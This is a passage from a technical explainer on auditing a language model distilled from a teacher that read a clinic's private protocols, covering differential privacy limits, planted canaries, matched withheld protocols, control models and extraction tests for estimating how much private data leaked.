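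The clinic could instead treat each protocol, together with everything the teacher derived from it, as one record. This is closer to what the clinic wants to protect, but harder to achieve. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, fine-tuning a language model with differential privacy typically requires at least tens of thousands of records, but the clinic has only 2,000 protocols. A number listed in twelve protocols would still have only a twelfth of the protection. The clinic would also have to trace each answer to every protocol that influenced it, which is difficult when the search tool returns ten at a time. The guarantee also doesn't cover what the base model learned before the private training began.

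Adding the privacy noise earlier, when the teacher writes its answers, would protect every student trained on them, because later processing can't weaken the guarantee. But a teacher under a strong protocol-level guarantee could rarely state a number that appears in only one protocol. The student might then learn how to write from the answers, but learn few of the clinic's facts.

Audits are still useful after differentially private training. In *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) attacked synthetic text made from four private datasets. For unusual records, the best attack had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.83 without differential privacy and 0.55 to 0.65 with it. About 40% of the remaining leakage came from a tenth of the records, and different records leaked in different releases. The clinic therefore could not tell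 in advance from the text alone which protocols would remain exposed.

### The order of work for an audit

Some of the most useful evidence is impossible to collect after training. Before the teacher reads the store, the clinic should take these steps:

1. Write down the largest leak it will tolerate, the tests it will run and the thresholds it will use.
2. Write the test questions, then flip coins to decide which protocol in each matched pair to withhold from the teacher.
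3. Plant canaries in the teacher's copy of the store, with enough questions about them to give several different frequencies.
4. Save the earlier model, the training code and settings, the order of the examples and a record of which protocols the teacher retrieved for each question.

With the saved model, the clinic can train controls that differ from the student only in the documents. By contrast, *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) used a reference model that had trained on less data than the model under test, and the paper acknowledges that some of the apparent leakage may be the tested model's better coding ability.

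An auditor with full access can then work from the cheapest and most direct tests to the more expensive ones:

1. Check the training data for canary codes and copied passages, and count how often the sampled facts appear.
2. Train the control and the positive controls. Run every test on the positive controls first, and set aside any test that misses even heavily repeated facts.
3. Rank the canary codes, and compare the student's scores on used and withheld protocols.
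4. Ask the closed-book questions in several wordings and both directions, with the search tool off, and measure the probability margins.
5. Try to extract passages from the protocols and from the teacher's answers.
6. If the results are negative, retrain copies of the student and a suitable control on half of the facts, and test both on the other half.
7. Report an upper limit for each form and frequency of leak, with the sensitivity behind it.

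An auditor who can only exchange text with the student depends more heavily on the steps taken before training, and on the clinic's word that the search tool is off:

1. Ask for the canary codes first, many times each. A wrong code is no evidence of safety, but a student that produces the frequent codes and not the rare ones gives a rough detection limit.
2. Ask the same kinds of questions about used and withheld protocols. The coin flips make this comparison valid without a control model or any token probabilities.
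3. Ask about the randomly chosen facts and every fact the clinic can't afford to leak, sampling each answer repeatedly and marking it without knowing which group it belongs to.
4. Estimate the sensitivity from the canaries or from a similar open model with planted facts, and widen the limit to allow for the differences.

An auditor without planted canaries or withheld documents can still find a leak by getting the student to produce an arbitrary value such as 4417. But if the student produces no such values, and the auditor has no comparable model on which to measure the questions' sensitivity, the result sets no upper limit on how much the student has stored.
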